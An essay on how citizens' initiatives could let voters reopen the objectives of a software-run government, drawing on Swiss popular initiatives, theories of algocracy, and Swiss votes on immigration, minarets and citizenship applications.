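# Citizen petitions and initiatives as triggers for reviewing an automated government's objectives

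## What a petition against an automated government's objectives would have to do

A citizens' initiative is the right to make a public authority respond to a proposal by collecting a set number of signatures. Depending on the country, the authority must answer the signers, debate the proposal or put it to a popular vote. The main models are Switzerland, where initiatives bind the government; California, where campaigns pay for signatures; and the European Union, where the authority must answer but doesn't have to act.

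The same right could apply to a government run by software. An automated administrator is a software system that makes or carries out a government's decisions to meet set objectives. Its objectives are the aims people have given it and how much weight each one gets. Voters may come to think those aims are wrong, and a trigger is one way to let them reopen the matter. A trigger is a rule that requires someone to reply, review the objectives or hold a vote once enough people have signed a petition. No country has such a trigger for a whole government, because none has yet handed its whole government to software.

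### How much governments have handed over

Nearly all governments in the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy democracies, have adopted AI, according to the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a working group article from September 2026. Most of this use does not involve policy decisions. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026) cites an EU analysis of 250 cases, in which AI mainly supported service delivery, followed by internal management, and assisted policy decisions in only a few.

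The United Arab Emirates unveiled a government AI platform, FedAI, at a Cabinet meeting on 25 November 2026, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the aim is to transform half of government operations within two years. Officials describe the division of labour as "Human leads, AI enables", Huda Al Hashimi's phrase in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In September, Al Amir reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that the Cabinet's own AI has the rank of adviser.

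Albania has an AI "minister", Diella. In November, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a procurement system in which Diella would oversee technical specifications, budget ceilings and bid evaluation. According to the government's Media and Information Agency, in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, work on building the system was only about to start, and decision-making "will remain human". Kokonozi (2026) reported for the public broadcaster, in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella soon.

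Officials in both countries formally have the final say, but announcements are poor evidence of whether they have it in practice. Henderson and Scrimgeour warn of a drift in which authority "quietly migrates from humans to opaque AI systems" while the institutions stay formally democratic. Agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out their own steps, makes that drift easier. According to the OECD article, a person sets such a system's goal and boundaries but does not direct each step. As more of an administration works that way, the choice of goal becomes more of what is left for people to argue about.

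### One decision and the objective behind it

Suppose a tax office lets software choose whom to audit. The software picks a café owner because a supplier misfiled an invoice. She appeals, the office corrects the record and the audit stops.

Her successful appeal did not change the software's objective. Suppose the office has set the software to find as many underpayments as possible per hour of staff time. Small cash businesses are quick to check, so auditors will keep going to cafés and will seldom visit a company with subsidiaries in six countries, where a single case might take a year but recover far more money. Every audit could be correct, and every appeal could rightly fail, under a policy that most voters would reject if they saw it written down.

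Existing remedies mostly apply to individual decisions. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, describes a proposal by the legal scholars Crawford and Schultz for three rights: notice that an algorithm has singled a person out, a hearing at which that person can examine the evidence and the logic, and review by an impartial adjudicator. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, since replaced, gave people a qualified right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. To use such rights, a person needs a decision to complain about. People who petition against an objective need not have been harmed themselves, and they don't ask for past decisions to be changed. They have to identify the objective they oppose and, if they want more than a review, say what should replace it.

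People outside the system cannot always easily tell a bad objective from a programming fault. Either may produce a hundred similar complaints, but a new objective will not repair a fault.

### Where the objectives are, and what it takes to change them

Objectives may be written as a charter in ordinary language, with clauses such as "house families with children first, then go by time on the waiting list". The software applies the text directly, or engineers translate it into code. The charter can be amended like a statute, so petitioners can quote the old clause and draft a new one, and voters can read both. But rewording a clause as vague as "have due regard to the elderly" could have no effect on what the software does, so someone has to compare the system's behaviour before and after the amendment.

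In an optimiser, which is software that searches possible policies for the one with the best score, the objectives are terms and numbers in a formula. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of traffic lights and speed limits that should keep traffic flowing while minimising casualties. The two aims conflict, and a weight settles how much of one to give up for the other. Let D be the hours drivers lose in a year, C the expected number of serious injuries, and w the weight on each injury. The software picks the plan with the lowest value of

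D + w × C

In an invented example, plan A causes 1,000,000 hours of delay and 40 injuries, and plan B causes 1,200,000 hours and 30 injuries. Plan B scores better when 1,200,000 + 30w is less than 1,000,000 + 40w, or when w is above 20,000. The weight w is therefore the number of hours of delay the city will accept to prevent one injury.

A petition could state an exact value for w, and an engineer can change it in seconds. But with only these two plans available, raising w from 10,000 to 19,000 would change nothing on the streets, while raising it to 21,000 would switch the whole city to plan B. Voters cannot know where the switch happens unless the operator publishes what the software would do at several weights. Changing a weight also cannot add an aim that the formula leaves out, so if noise is not in the formula, petitioners have to ask for a new term.

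Some designs do not use a single score. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study from Thailand, describes an optimiser that keeps competing aims separate so that people can see the trade-offs and deliberate over them. A petition against such a system would contest the choice among the trade-offs, and perhaps who makes it.

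A trained model may have no written objectives. As Danaher points out, people need not choose a learning algorithm's rules in advance, because training on large datasets generates them. The system's objectives are then regular tendencies in its behaviour, which engineers discover largely by testing. To change them, engineers retrain the model on other examples or with other feedback, then test it again. Retraining may not fully correct the problem, or it may change behaviour that nobody had complained about. Since there is no text to amend, petitioners can instead describe what the system ought to do in stated cases and demand that an independent body test the retrained model on them.

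A real administrator would probably combine a charter at the top, weights in the budget software and a trained model that reads applications. A vote that only amended the charter might leave the weights and the model unchanged. To have a practical effect, the result has to bind the people who set the weights and train the model, and give them a deadline.

### Why rule by software needs a way to reopen its goals

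Sætra's defence of rule by AI depends on people keeping control of the objectives. Its first premise is that a society should evaluate policies by its fundamental moral values, and that finding those values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that the society should implement the policies that rate best by those values. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions. This last premise is an assumption about the future; Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 could support a full technocracy. To isolate the political questions, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" that accepts goals and constraints and outperforms human experts, though nobody can work out how.

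Sætra then takes up five objections:

- People need full political participation to be satisfied.
- They will not accept a government in which they take no part.
- Computers should not make decisions that affect human wellbeing.
- Nobody can fully control a system that nobody understands.
- It becomes unclear who answers for the results.

Sætra replies to the first two objections that citizens would still debate the direction of society, and might find that debate easier to join than one about technical policy. On wellbeing, he argues that a strict ban would also rule out software already used for loans and bail, and even brake assistance in cars. Politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and can judge them by results. A human council or the system's producers could take responsibility.

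These replies hold only if the system is supervised and has a backup in case it fails or people want to scale it back, and if humans decide its fundamental goals through a democratic process. Sætra suggests that humans could set these goals by keeping representative democracy but narrowing its remit, appointing a council to give the AI its direction, or letting the public help design the algorithms, as the WeBuildAI project did for a service that transports donated food.

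All of these answer the question of who sets the goals. Sætra does not say how a citizen who thinks the goals are wrong can get them reopened, how many others would have to agree, or what happens if the council prefers not to change them. This is a serious gap because Sætra's defence is conditional on public control of the goals. Values change, and the software would keep pursuing the old ones efficiently. If the only people able to reopen the goals decline to do so, the public has lost that control, even if the council still meets and the machines still work.

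Voters who dislike an automated government's goals can elect another parliament. That may be enough when the parties disagree about a goal, but it helps much less when all the large parties support or ignore it, because a vote for a candidate covers every issue at once. An initiative lets voters correct one policy and keep their representative. Sætra has since sounded more cautious about technocracy, saying in *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, that "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

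Danaher doubts that participation would survive in an "algocracy", meaning a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part in public decisions. Danaher argues that legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithmic systems threatens legitimacy because it reduces the scope for both. In Danaher's example, an algorithm at an Amazon warehouse puts goods wherever there is shelf space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions.

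Danaher does not want to remove such systems, since they can bring better results and sometimes fairer treatment, but keeping people involved is difficult. Human review may be impossible where the process cannot be interpreted. Where review is possible, citizens and courts would rely on experts to explain the process, and a knowledgeable few would then rule instead of the algorithm.

A trigger would meet part of this objection by giving people a way to take part. They could say that they would accept more delay for fewer injuries without following the traffic software's calculations. But Danaher argues that knowing a system's general purpose is not enough, and that citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors by which it reaches its results. By that standard, a right to petition is worth little unless the operator also publishes those factors. Citizens would also still depend on experts,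 because somebody has to draft the petition.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disputes that opacity itself is the problem. It argues that opaque government loses legitimacy because it leads to violations of public rights and obligations, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense. The paper concludes that the case against algocracy needs other grounds, not that algocracy is legitimate. The lack of any means to reopen the goals seems a good candidate, since a perfectly transparent system could have the same defect.

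### The instruments and their four settings

Three instruments could serve as the trigger. A direct initiative puts the signers' own proposal to a popular vote, so voters could replace a clause of the charter or set the weight given to injuries. An agenda initiative requires an authority to consider a proposal, but not to adopt it or hold a vote. It suits a trained model better because the signers can describe a problem and leave the remedy to engineers. A veto referendum puts a law already passed to a popular vote before it takes effect. Voters could use it to stop a change of objectives made by law, but they could not veto an operator's retraining of the model unless the rules treated retraining as a change that needs public notice.

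Any trigger has four settings. The first is the signature threshold, which is the number or share of eligible people who must sign. Brazil's Congress must take up a citizens' bill if 1% of the national electorate signs it, including at least 0.3% in each of five states. British Columbia requires signatures from 10% of registered voters in every electoral district, and only one of at least 14 attempts since 1995 has gathered enough.

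The collection window, the time allowed for gathering signatures, can matter as much as the threshold. In a country of five million voters, a 2% threshold means 100,000 signatures. Petitioners would need 1,000 a day over 100 days, which calls for a large organisation, or 200 a day over 500 days. However, if the operator updates the software every month, a long window may leave petitioners collecting signatures against a version that no longer runs, so their petition should name the objective rather than the version.

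The admissibility check determines whether a petition's content is allowed, however much support it has. It is one of the qualification rules, which also cover a petition's form, the validity of its signatures and their geographic spread. Someone has to be able to refuse, for example, a proposal to deny housing to a religious minority. But an operator with that power could also refuse any proposal it found inconvenient, which is a strong reason to give the check to someone else.

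The last setting is whether the outcome is binding. The authority must carry out a binding outcome but need only consider an advisory one. A vote's effect can also depend on a counter-proposal, which is an alternative that the authority puts forward in answer to an initiative, and on a turnout quorum, which is the share of voters who must take part for the result to count. Taiwan's referendum law of 2003 set the quorum at 50%, and none of the first six national questions under it reached that figure. Governments can also abolish the right of initiative, as the Irish Free State's did in 1928 after the opposition had gathered signatures against the oath of allegiance.

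## Switzerland: initiatives that bind the government

Swiss voters can use the federal popular initiative to add a clause to the constitution even when the government and Parliament both oppose it. This direct initiative has existed in its present form since 1891. On 29 November 2026, for example, 59.8% of voters approved an initiative to restrict fireworks. The popular initiative is the nearest working model for a trigger that would let signers set an automated administrator's objectives themselves.

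The initiative can change only the constitution, not ordinary laws, so a new clause may have little practical effect until Parliament passes a law to implement it. Similarly, a new clause in an automated government's charter would do little until engineers changed the model's weights.

### From committee to ballot

A committee of 7 to 27 voters drafts the text and sends it to the Federal Chancellery, the government's central administrative office. The Chancellery checks the form of the signature list and can change a misleading title, but it does not judge whether the proposal is a good idea. It then publishes the title, the text and the committee members' names in the Federal Gazette.

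From that day the committee has 18 months to deliver 100,000 valid signatures, or about 183 a day. Voters sign by hand and their communes check the names against the electoral roll, though some forged signatures have got through. An initiative that misses the deadline fails. The Chancellery published the text of a "Bitcoin initiative" on 31 December 2024, and its notice *Fristablauf* (Bundeskanzlei, 2026) announced that the deadline had passed on 30 June 2026 without enough signatures. By April 2025 campaigners had launched 539 federal initiatives, and 153 had failed at this stage.

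The committee can submit either a finished constitutional article, which Parliament cannot alter, or a general suggestion. If Parliament agrees with a general suggestion, it writes the article. If it disagrees, the people vote on whether it must write one anyway. Nobody has submitted a general suggestion since 1980, according to Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025), a factsheet from the Swiss Parliament's staff. Campaigners probably avoid it because it leaves the drafting to the people they are trying to overrule. Petitions against a trained model could have the same problem, because they would leave the remedy to engineers.

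Parliament then rules on whether the initiative is valid. It must reject all or part of a text that fails any of these tests:

- Unity of form: the text is either a finished article or a general suggestion, and does not mix the two.
- Unity of subject: the parts of the text have a real connection, so that voters need not accept one measure to get another.
- Peremptory international law: the text respects the rules that no state may set aside, such as the bans on genocide, torture and slavery.

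A conflict with an ordinary treaty or with minority rights is not a reason to reject an initiative, unless those rights are part of peremptory international law. This is why a ban on building minarets could go to a vote in 2009.

The weakness of this admissibility check is that Parliament judges challenges to its own policies and no court reviews its ruling. Parliament has seldom invalidated initiatives, though. By March 2025 it had declared four wholly invalid and one partly invalid. One of them, which called for a temporary cut in military spending, failed because nobody could have carried it out in the time it set. The procedure also favours petitioners, because if the two chambers disagree about validity, the initiative is valid as long as the chamber that considers it valid confirms its decision. An operator of government software with a similar power would need similar limits, with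 a short list of grounds for refusal and a second body that must agree to every refusal.

Parliament also recommends a yes or a no, and may offer a counter-proposal. It has 30 months from when the committee hands in the signatures, and can take another year if either chamber adopts a counter-proposal. The vote follows within ten months, or up to 16 in a year with federal elections. Including the time for collecting signatures, an initiative can take 58 months without a counter-proposal and 70 with one. An automated administrator updated monthly would have had about 60 versions in that time.

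To pass, an initiative needs a double majority of the people voting and of the cantons, Switzerland's member states. Each canton's vote goes to the side that wins there. Six cantons have only half a vote each, according to Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Referendum*, so there are 23 votes in all and an initiative needs 12. Appenzell Innerrhoden has half a vote for about 16,000 residents, while Zurich has one vote for about 1.6 million, so a resident of Appenzell Innerrhoden has roughly fifty times the weight of a Zurich resident in this count. In 2020 an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for abuses by their foreign subsidiaries won 50.7% of the popular vote but failed because only 8.5 cantons supported it. A similar rule for an automated government would protect regions that the majority might neglect, but it would also let a minority keep an objective that most voters want to change.

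Switzerland has no turnout quorum. Turnout in the fireworks vote was 48.3%, so the initiative would have failed under the 50% quorum in Taiwan's 2003 law.

Petitioners can also demand an entirely new constitution, but they may not supply the draft. If voters agree, Switzerland elects a new Parliament and a new Federal Council, its seven-member government, to write the new text. Those who defended the old constitution do not automatically write its replacement. Only one such initiative has gathered enough signatures since 1891, and more than 70% of voters rejected it in 1935.

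### How the threshold fell

The present initiative required 50,000 signatures when it began in 1891. Parliament and voters doubled the requirement in 1977, but because it is a fixed number rather than a share of the electorate, population growth and the extension of the vote have made it steadily easier to meet.

| Year | Signatures required | Eligible voters | Share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
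| 1891 | 50,000 | about 660,000 | 7.6% |
| 1966 | 50,000 | 1,580,573 | 3.2% |
| 1977, before the increase | 50,000 | about 3.8 million | 1.3% |
| 1977, after the increase | 100,000 | about 3.8 million | 2.6% |
| September 2026 | 100,000 | 5,677,306 | 1.8% |

The share of voters who must sign an initiative fell most steeply in 1971, when women gained the federal vote and the electorate more than doubled. If the 1891 share still applied, a committee would now need about 431,000 signatures.

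Initiatives became much more common over the same period. They averaged less than one a year from 1891 to 1970, more than two a year from the 1970s and more than four a year since 2000, according to Le News' *Chart of the week the rising number of popular initiatives in Switzerland* (2022). The falling threshold probably helped, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. The required share of voters had already dropped by more than half by 1966, when initiatives were still rare. Doubling the signature requirement in 1977 did not bring the numbers back down, even though campaigns had also just lost the right to collect signatures indefinitely.

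Other changes gave people more reason to start an initiative. SwissCommunity's *The federal popular initiative* points to the gradual transfer of powers from the cantons to the federal government, which left more to contest at national level. Swissinfo's *Initiatives* reports that political parties also began using initiatives, which were meant for people outside Parliament, though with little success. By the end of 2013, Karl Vogler, a member of Parliament, was asking for ways to limit new initiatives. *Volksinitiativen*, from the Swiss political chronicle Année politique suisse, is sceptical about talk of a flood of initiatives, since ten had failed to gather enough signatures that year and nine the year before. Evidently, a signature threshold below 2% can still stop many campaigns.

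An automated government would face the same drift if its founders wrote a fixed number of signatures into the rules, but they would avoid it by setting a percentage instead.

### How initiatives lose and still change the law

Most initiatives that reach a vote fail. Année politique suisse's *Die politische Zahl* (2022) counts 24 successes among the 226 initiatives that voters had decided by the end of 2021. By the end of November 2026, 27 of about 245 had succeeded, or 11%. Voters rejected both initiatives on the ballot in November 2025, according to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse November 2025* (2026). In 2026 they rejected seven of eight, accepting only the fireworks initiative.

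Successful initiatives have become less rare. Bühlmann notes in *Initiatives populaires lancées d'année en année depuis 2007* that 11 of the first 19 to succeed passed in 1990 or later, and that most of the successful initiatives came from citizens' committees with fairly specific aims.

Committees also withdraw many initiatives before the vote, usually because of a counter-proposal. By April 2025, they had withdrawn 108 of the 370 that had gathered enough signatures, or 29%. From the end of 2007 to the end of 2023, Parliament recommended rejecting 90 initiatives. Committees withdrew 19 of the 34 for which it offered a counter-proposal and five of the 56 for which it did not. (These totals combine four parliamentary terms in the Parliament staff's factsheet.) Parliament is more likely to make an offer when an initiative looks popular, so the offers may not explain the whole difference. Both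 sides have good reason to bargain. The committee has a text that Parliament cannot edit and about a one-in-nine chance of winning with it. Parliament can remove the risk of an unwelcome constitutional clause by giving the campaigners part of what they want.

A direct counter-proposal is an alternative constitutional text on the same ballot. Until 1987 voters could approve the initiative or the counter-proposal but not both, which split the votes of people who wanted change. In 1986, 16.7% of voters supported an initiative on funding for culture and 39.3% supported Parliament's alternative, so neither passed even though 56% had voted for some reform. Since 1987 voters have been able to approve both texts and say which they prefer if both pass. If one text gets more votes from the people on that question and the other gets more cantons, the text with the higher sum of the two percentages wins.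 For example, if text A gets 52% of the people and 45% of the cantons, and text B gets 48% and 55%, B wins by 103 to 97.

In March 2026, Swiss voters rejected an initiative to guarantee coins and banknotes, with 54.4% against, but the campaign still got much of what it wanted. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026) reports that Parliament's own constitutional text on the currency and the supply of cash won 73.4% of the vote and a majority in every canton.

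An indirect counter-proposal is usually an ordinary law, and it does not compete with the initiative on the ballot. Parliament can let the law proceed whatever happens to the initiative, or only if the initiative is withdrawn or defeated. It set this condition for the initiative on companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the initiative's defeat in 2020 brought in a milder law that requires large companies to report on such risks. Sometimes voters decide on the law before the initiative. The official voting booklet for March 2026, Bundeskanzlei's *Erläuterungen des Bundesrates* (2025), describes a law to tax married people individually as an indirect counter-proposal to an initiative on fair taxation. Voters approved that law with 54.3% before the initiative had come to a vote.

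Since 2010 a committee has also been able to withdraw an initiative on condition that voters do not reject the counter-proposal in a referendum, so campaigners don't give up their text for a law that then fails. But the committee, which has at most 27 members, can still withdraw an initiative by majority vote without having to consult the 100,000 people who signed it.

A counter-proposal could be especially useful for government software. Petitioners might demand a particular weight on road injuries, and engineers might find that a different weight, or a separate limit on injuries, would better achieve what the petitioners wanted. Voters could then choose between the two proposals after seeing the likely results of each.

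### The 2014 vote on immigration

On 9 February 2014 Swiss voters approved an initiative "against mass immigration" from the right-wing Swiss People's Party. It won 50.3% of the vote, a lead of about 19,000 votes out of 2.9 million, and 14.5 of the 23 cantonal votes. The new constitutional article required annual limits and quotas on residence permits for foreigners, with priority for Swiss citizens in the job market. It gave the government three years to renegotiate any treaty that conflicted with it.

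Immigration quotas were incompatible with a 1999 agreement that gave Swiss and European Union citizens the right to live and work in each other's territory. The agreement was one of a package of seven, known as Bilaterals I, which also covers matters such as trade barriers and air transport. If one of the seven agreements ends, they all end. The EU refused to renegotiate free movement. When the Swiss government would not sign an extension of free movement to Croatia, a new EU member, the EU limited Swiss participation in its Horizon 2020 research programme.

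In December 2016, with the deadline two months away, Parliament passed a law that contained no quotas for EU citizens. It requires employers to report vacancies in occupations with high unemployment to the public job centres, then wait five working days before advertising them elsewhere. Job centres can propose suitable candidates, whom the employer must consider but need not hire. Registered jobseekers get this head start whatever their nationality. The Swiss People's Party accused Parliament of breaking the constitution.

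The article is still in the constitution, but no court can enforce it against the law, because Article 190 requires the Federal Supreme Court to apply federal laws even when they are unconstitutional. Opponents could have forced a popular vote on the law with 50,000 signatures, but defeating it would have left the Federal Council to implement the article, and the Council also wanted to keep the EU agreements. The Swiss People's Party did not seek a vote. The political scientist Nenad Stojanović, who hoped that voters would settle the question, tried to force one but gathered too few signatures.

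There is a serious defence of what Parliament did. The article required the government to renegotiate treaties but made no provision for the other side refusing. It also required quotas to serve Switzerland's overall economic interests. Parliament had to reconcile the article with the Bilaterals I package, which the same electorate had approved in 2000 with 67% of the vote. A majority of 19,000 for an article that did not mention ending the package is weak evidence that voters wanted to give it up. In 2020, 61.7% of voters rejected a Swiss People's Party initiative that explicitly proposed ending free movement with the EU.

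The 2020 result suggests that Parliament had judged the public's preference correctly, but it came almost four years after the law, so it can't have justified the decision at the time. Parliament could have asked voters in 2016 whether they preferred quotas or the treaties. It had an obvious occasion to do so, because a citizens' group had gathered enough signatures for an initiative to delete the 2014 article. Parliament put no alternative to the voters, and the group withdrew its initiative in 2017, after the mild law had passed. The quota provision is still in the constitution, although nobody intends to impose quotas.

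Other initiatives have also been implemented slowly or only in part. Bühlmann observes that winning a vote is only the start for campaigners, citing the Alpine initiative. In 1994 voters approved this initiative, which was meant to move freight crossing the Alps from road to rail within ten years. In 2023 lorries still made about 900,000 crossings, above the legal target of 650,000.

One response is to write a precise text that leaves the authorities no choice, though such a text may be harder to pass. Voters approved the deportation of foreign criminals in 2010. The Swiss People's Party thought Parliament's plans to carry this out were too soft, so it launched a second initiative with a detailed list of offences that would lead to deportation without any further law. Parliament declared this initiative partly invalid because it defined peremptory international law too narrowly. In February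 2016, 58.9% of voters rejected the rest.

An automated government would still have this problem. Suppose voters tell an automated housing office to put long-term residents first, but a treaty already built into the system as a fixed constraint requires equal treatment of newcomers. The system would give long-term residents priority only in the few cases where the treaty allowed it, yet engineers could truthfully report that they had added the new objective. To prevent this, the initiative would have to specify which rule gives way, and whoever tests the system afterwards would need the power to order a correction.

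### The 2026 vote on a ten-million limit

The Swiss People's Party's next major immigration initiative did specify which agreements Switzerland would have to give up. "No to ten million Switzerland" would have required the country to keep its permanent resident population below ten million until 2050. *Volksinitiative «Keine 10‐Millionen‐Schweiz!»* (Binswanger and Föllmi, 2026) explains that once the population passed 9.5 million, the authorities would have had to act, particularly on asylum and family reunification, and renegotiate agreements that contributed to population growth. If the population passed ten million, Switzerland would have had to withdraw from those agreements and, after two years, from free movement with the EU, which would have ended the whole Bilaterals I package.

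On 14 June 2026, 54.8% of voters rejected the proposed population cap of 10 million, as did cantons holding 13 of the 23 cantonal votes. Turnout was nearly 59%, against an average of about 46% between 2011 and 2019, according to Le News' *Swiss say no to a 10m population cap* (2026). The two sides had declared 15.5 million francs of campaign spending by mid-May, the most for any federal initiative since disclosure became compulsory.

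After the vote, the research institute gfs.bern surveyed 3,305 eligible voters for the Federal Chancellery. In its *Analyse VOX Juin 2026* (2026), 44% of no voters gave a criticism of the initiative itself as their first reason. Some said it would not solve the problems (16%), some had moral or humanitarian objections (14%), and others found it too extreme (9%). Fewer began with international relations (24%, including 10% who mentioned the loss of Bilaterals I) or the economy (22%). Among yes voters, 42% began with immigration and 41% with the effects of population growth, such as crowding and rents. Only 5% began with protecting natural resources, although the campaign had also called its proposal the "sustainability initiative".

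In the survey, 62% of no voters and 95% of yes voters agreed that population growth was overloading the country's infrastructure. gfs.bern concludes that doubts about the remedy decided the vote more than denial of the problem did. Voters gave these reasons after the vote and may have picked up some of them from the campaign, but the gap between the two answers is large.

Support also varied with trust in the Federal Council. The initiative won 68% among voters with little trust in it and 33% among those with a great deal. The voters most likely to support the initiative would therefore have relied on a government they distrusted to carry it out, which may be one reason its text left the government so little discretion.

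Parliament had put no counter-proposal on the ballot, so people who voted no but worried about infrastructure could not vote for a milder measure. Monika Rühl, head of the business federation Economiesuisse, welcomed the result but called it a "yellow card" for Switzerland's political and business leaders, Le News reports. She said the federal and cantonal authorities would have to respond better to public concern, especially over asylum, and that companies should make more use of workers already in the country.

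## Minorities and the majority's initiative: Swiss votes on minarets and citizenship

More than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreigners, so many of the people whom the ten-million limit would have affected could not vote on it. Minorities with full voting rights can also lose under an initiative system, either because they are too few to reach the signature threshold or because a majority reaches it and uses the vote against them. Lowering the threshold helps small groups start initiatives, but it also helps their opponents.

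### How many members of a small group must sign

Let g be a group's share of the electorate, s the fraction of its members who sign, and t the threshold as a share of the electorate. Without outside help, the group can qualify an initiative only if

g × s ≥ t

The Swiss signature threshold is now about 1.8% of the electorate. To qualify an initiative on its own, a group with 5% of the electorate would need signatures from about 35% of its members, and a group with 1.5% could not qualify one even if every member signed. The table gives the fraction of members who must sign at other thresholds.

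| Group's share of the electorate | Threshold 1% | Threshold 2% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33% | 67% | cannot qualify | cannot qualify |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

Raising the threshold from 2% to 5% is therefore a poor way to protect the 3% group. That group could no longer start an initiative alone, while the 60% group could still start one against it with signatures from one member in twelve. Groups with money, free time and existing organisations also tend to have a higher s. Critics made this complaint about the parents who petitioned against new school hours in Boston.

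Most small groups need allies. If a is the fraction of everyone else who signs, the condition becomes

g × s + (1 − g) × a ≥ t

Suppose the threshold is 2% of the electorate and a fifth of the 3% group signs. The group supplies 0.6%, and about one in 70 of the other voters must sign to make up the rest. A group that its neighbours like or ignore can probably find that many, but a group that they dislike may not, even though it is the most likely to need the trigger.

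*Race and the Use of Local Initiatives in American Cities* reports that larger, racially homogeneous cities have the most local initiatives that qualify for the ballot. This may be because campaigners can collect signatures more easily from one large group, but such cities may differ from others in many ways.

### Signatures from many regions

Some places, such as Brazil and British Columbia, also require signatures from several regions. Imagine a country with five million voters split equally among ten regions. An initiative needs signatures from 2% of all voters (100,000), including at least 1% of the voters in each of six regions (5,000 per region). Two minorities have 300,000 voters each, and 40% of each group signs, so each collects 120,000 signatures.

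One minority is spread evenly across the country. It collects 12,000 signatures in every region and qualifies easily. The other minority has 270,000 voters in a single region and about 3,300 in each of the other nine. It meets the signature requirement only in its home region, and would fail to qualify even if every member signed.

The scattered minority would have qualified without the regional rule, which helps such groups qualify only if lawmakers accept a lower national threshold in return. A scattered minority of 150,000 with the same signing rate would collect 60,000 signatures, too few under a plain 2% rule but enough under a rule of 1% nationally and 0.5% in each of six regions. The regional rule could also protect such a minority from a hostile campaign with support in only one part of the country.

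Signatures for a Swiss federal initiative can come from anywhere in the country. Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton, has about 4% of Swiss voters, so it could qualify an initiative alone if 44% of them signed. Requiring a minimum number of signatures from every canton would prevent this. The double majority, which requires approval by most cantons as well as most voters, instead favors concentrated minorities over scattered ones, because a minority that dominates a canton controls that canton's vote.

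A rule that requires signatures from every region gives each region a veto. In 2021 Idaho's legislature required signatures from 6% of voters in each of the state's 35 legislative districts, and the state's Supreme Court struck the law down within months. Matsusaka (2025) describes a wider pattern in which some American legislators have tried to make initiatives harder to use after successful campaigns on marijuana, the minimum wage, Medicaid and abortion rights. A regional rule may seem to protect minorities when its sponsors mainly want fewer initiatives, so an automated government's operator should not be able to set one.

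### The minaret ban

On 29 November 2009 Swiss voters banned the building of minarets, of which the country then had four. The dispute had begun in Wangen bei Olten, a small town where a Turkish cultural association wanted to put a minaret about six metres high on its building. Politicians from the Swiss People's Party and a small Christian party, the Federal Democratic Union, formed a committee and began collecting signatures for a ban in May 2007. They handed in 113,540 valid signatures in July 2008. The Federal Council and Parliament opposed the initiative, and a poll shortly before the vote found 37% in favour, but 57.5% of voters and cantons with 19.5 of the 23 cantonal votes approved it.

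The Federal Council had warned that the ban would breach the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects religious freedom and forbids discrimination. But a conflict with an ordinary treaty does not invalidate an initiative, though a conflict with peremptory international law does. The Council considered that peremptory law protects only the core of religious freedom, such as the freedom to hold a belief, and that Muslims could still worship in mosques without minarets. Parliament therefore declared the initiative valid.

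Muslims had little chance of reversing the result with an initiative of their own. The 2000 census counted about 311,000 Muslim residents, of whom only about 36,000 were Swiss citizens. Even if that number had doubled by 2009, Muslim citizens alone could not have supplied the 100,000 signatures an initiative needed. The requirement that a majority of cantons approve an initiative did not protect them either, since they were not a majority in any canton. The European Court of Human Rights rejected two complaints in 2011 because the applicants had no plans to build a minaret and so, in its view, were not victims of the ban.

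An automated government would need a broader admissibility check than Switzerland's, one that could also reject proposals for being discriminatory. Reviewers would have to run the system with the proposed change to see who would lose, as well as read the text, because a proposal can disadvantage a group without naming it. For example, if petitioners asked a housing system to give more weight to years of residence, recent immigrants would move down the waiting list.

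### Votes on individual citizenship applications

Immigrants who want to become Swiss also need citizenship of the municipality where they live. Until the early 2000s, most municipalities let their voters decide on each applicant, usually by a show of hands at a citizens' assembly. A few held secret ballots after sending every voter a leaflet about the applicants.

For *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), the political scientists Hainmueller and Hangartner collected the leaflets and results for 2,429 of these secret ballots, held in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. They knew what the voters had read, so they could compare applicants with similar descriptions but different countries of origin.

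On average, 37% of voters opposed an applicant, and about a quarter of applications failed. Applicants from the former Yugoslavia received about 15 percentage points more no votes than similar applicants from northern and western Europe, and applicants from Turkey about 13 points more. Both groups were around 30 points more likely to be rejected. A good command of German made almost no difference. Ten more years of residence and a university education each reduced the no vote by less than two points.

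Hainmueller and Hangartner found signs that voters used origin to guess how well an applicant had integrated, and also that they disliked some nationalities. Better qualifications helped applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia but not those from northern and western Europe, as one would expect if voters were less sure how well the first group had integrated. But the penalty for coming from Turkey or Yugoslavia was almost three times as large in the most xenophobic municipalities as in the least xenophobic, judging by how they had voted on immigration. The researchers attribute roughly 40% of the discrimination to guesswork and 60% to dislike.

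Some voters will have known things about their neighbours that the leaflets left out. But gossip should matter less in large towns, and the penalty there was about the same. The study covers only immigrants whose applications reached a vote, so it would miss anyone who didn't apply because they expected to lose.

In a 2008 poll, 88% of Swiss voters opposed discrimination by country of origin in citizenship decisions, according to Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013). This is a reason to distrust surveys as a guide to how a majority will vote on a minority in private. It does not prove that the same people answered one way and voted another, because the poll covered the whole country and took place after the secret ballots had ended.

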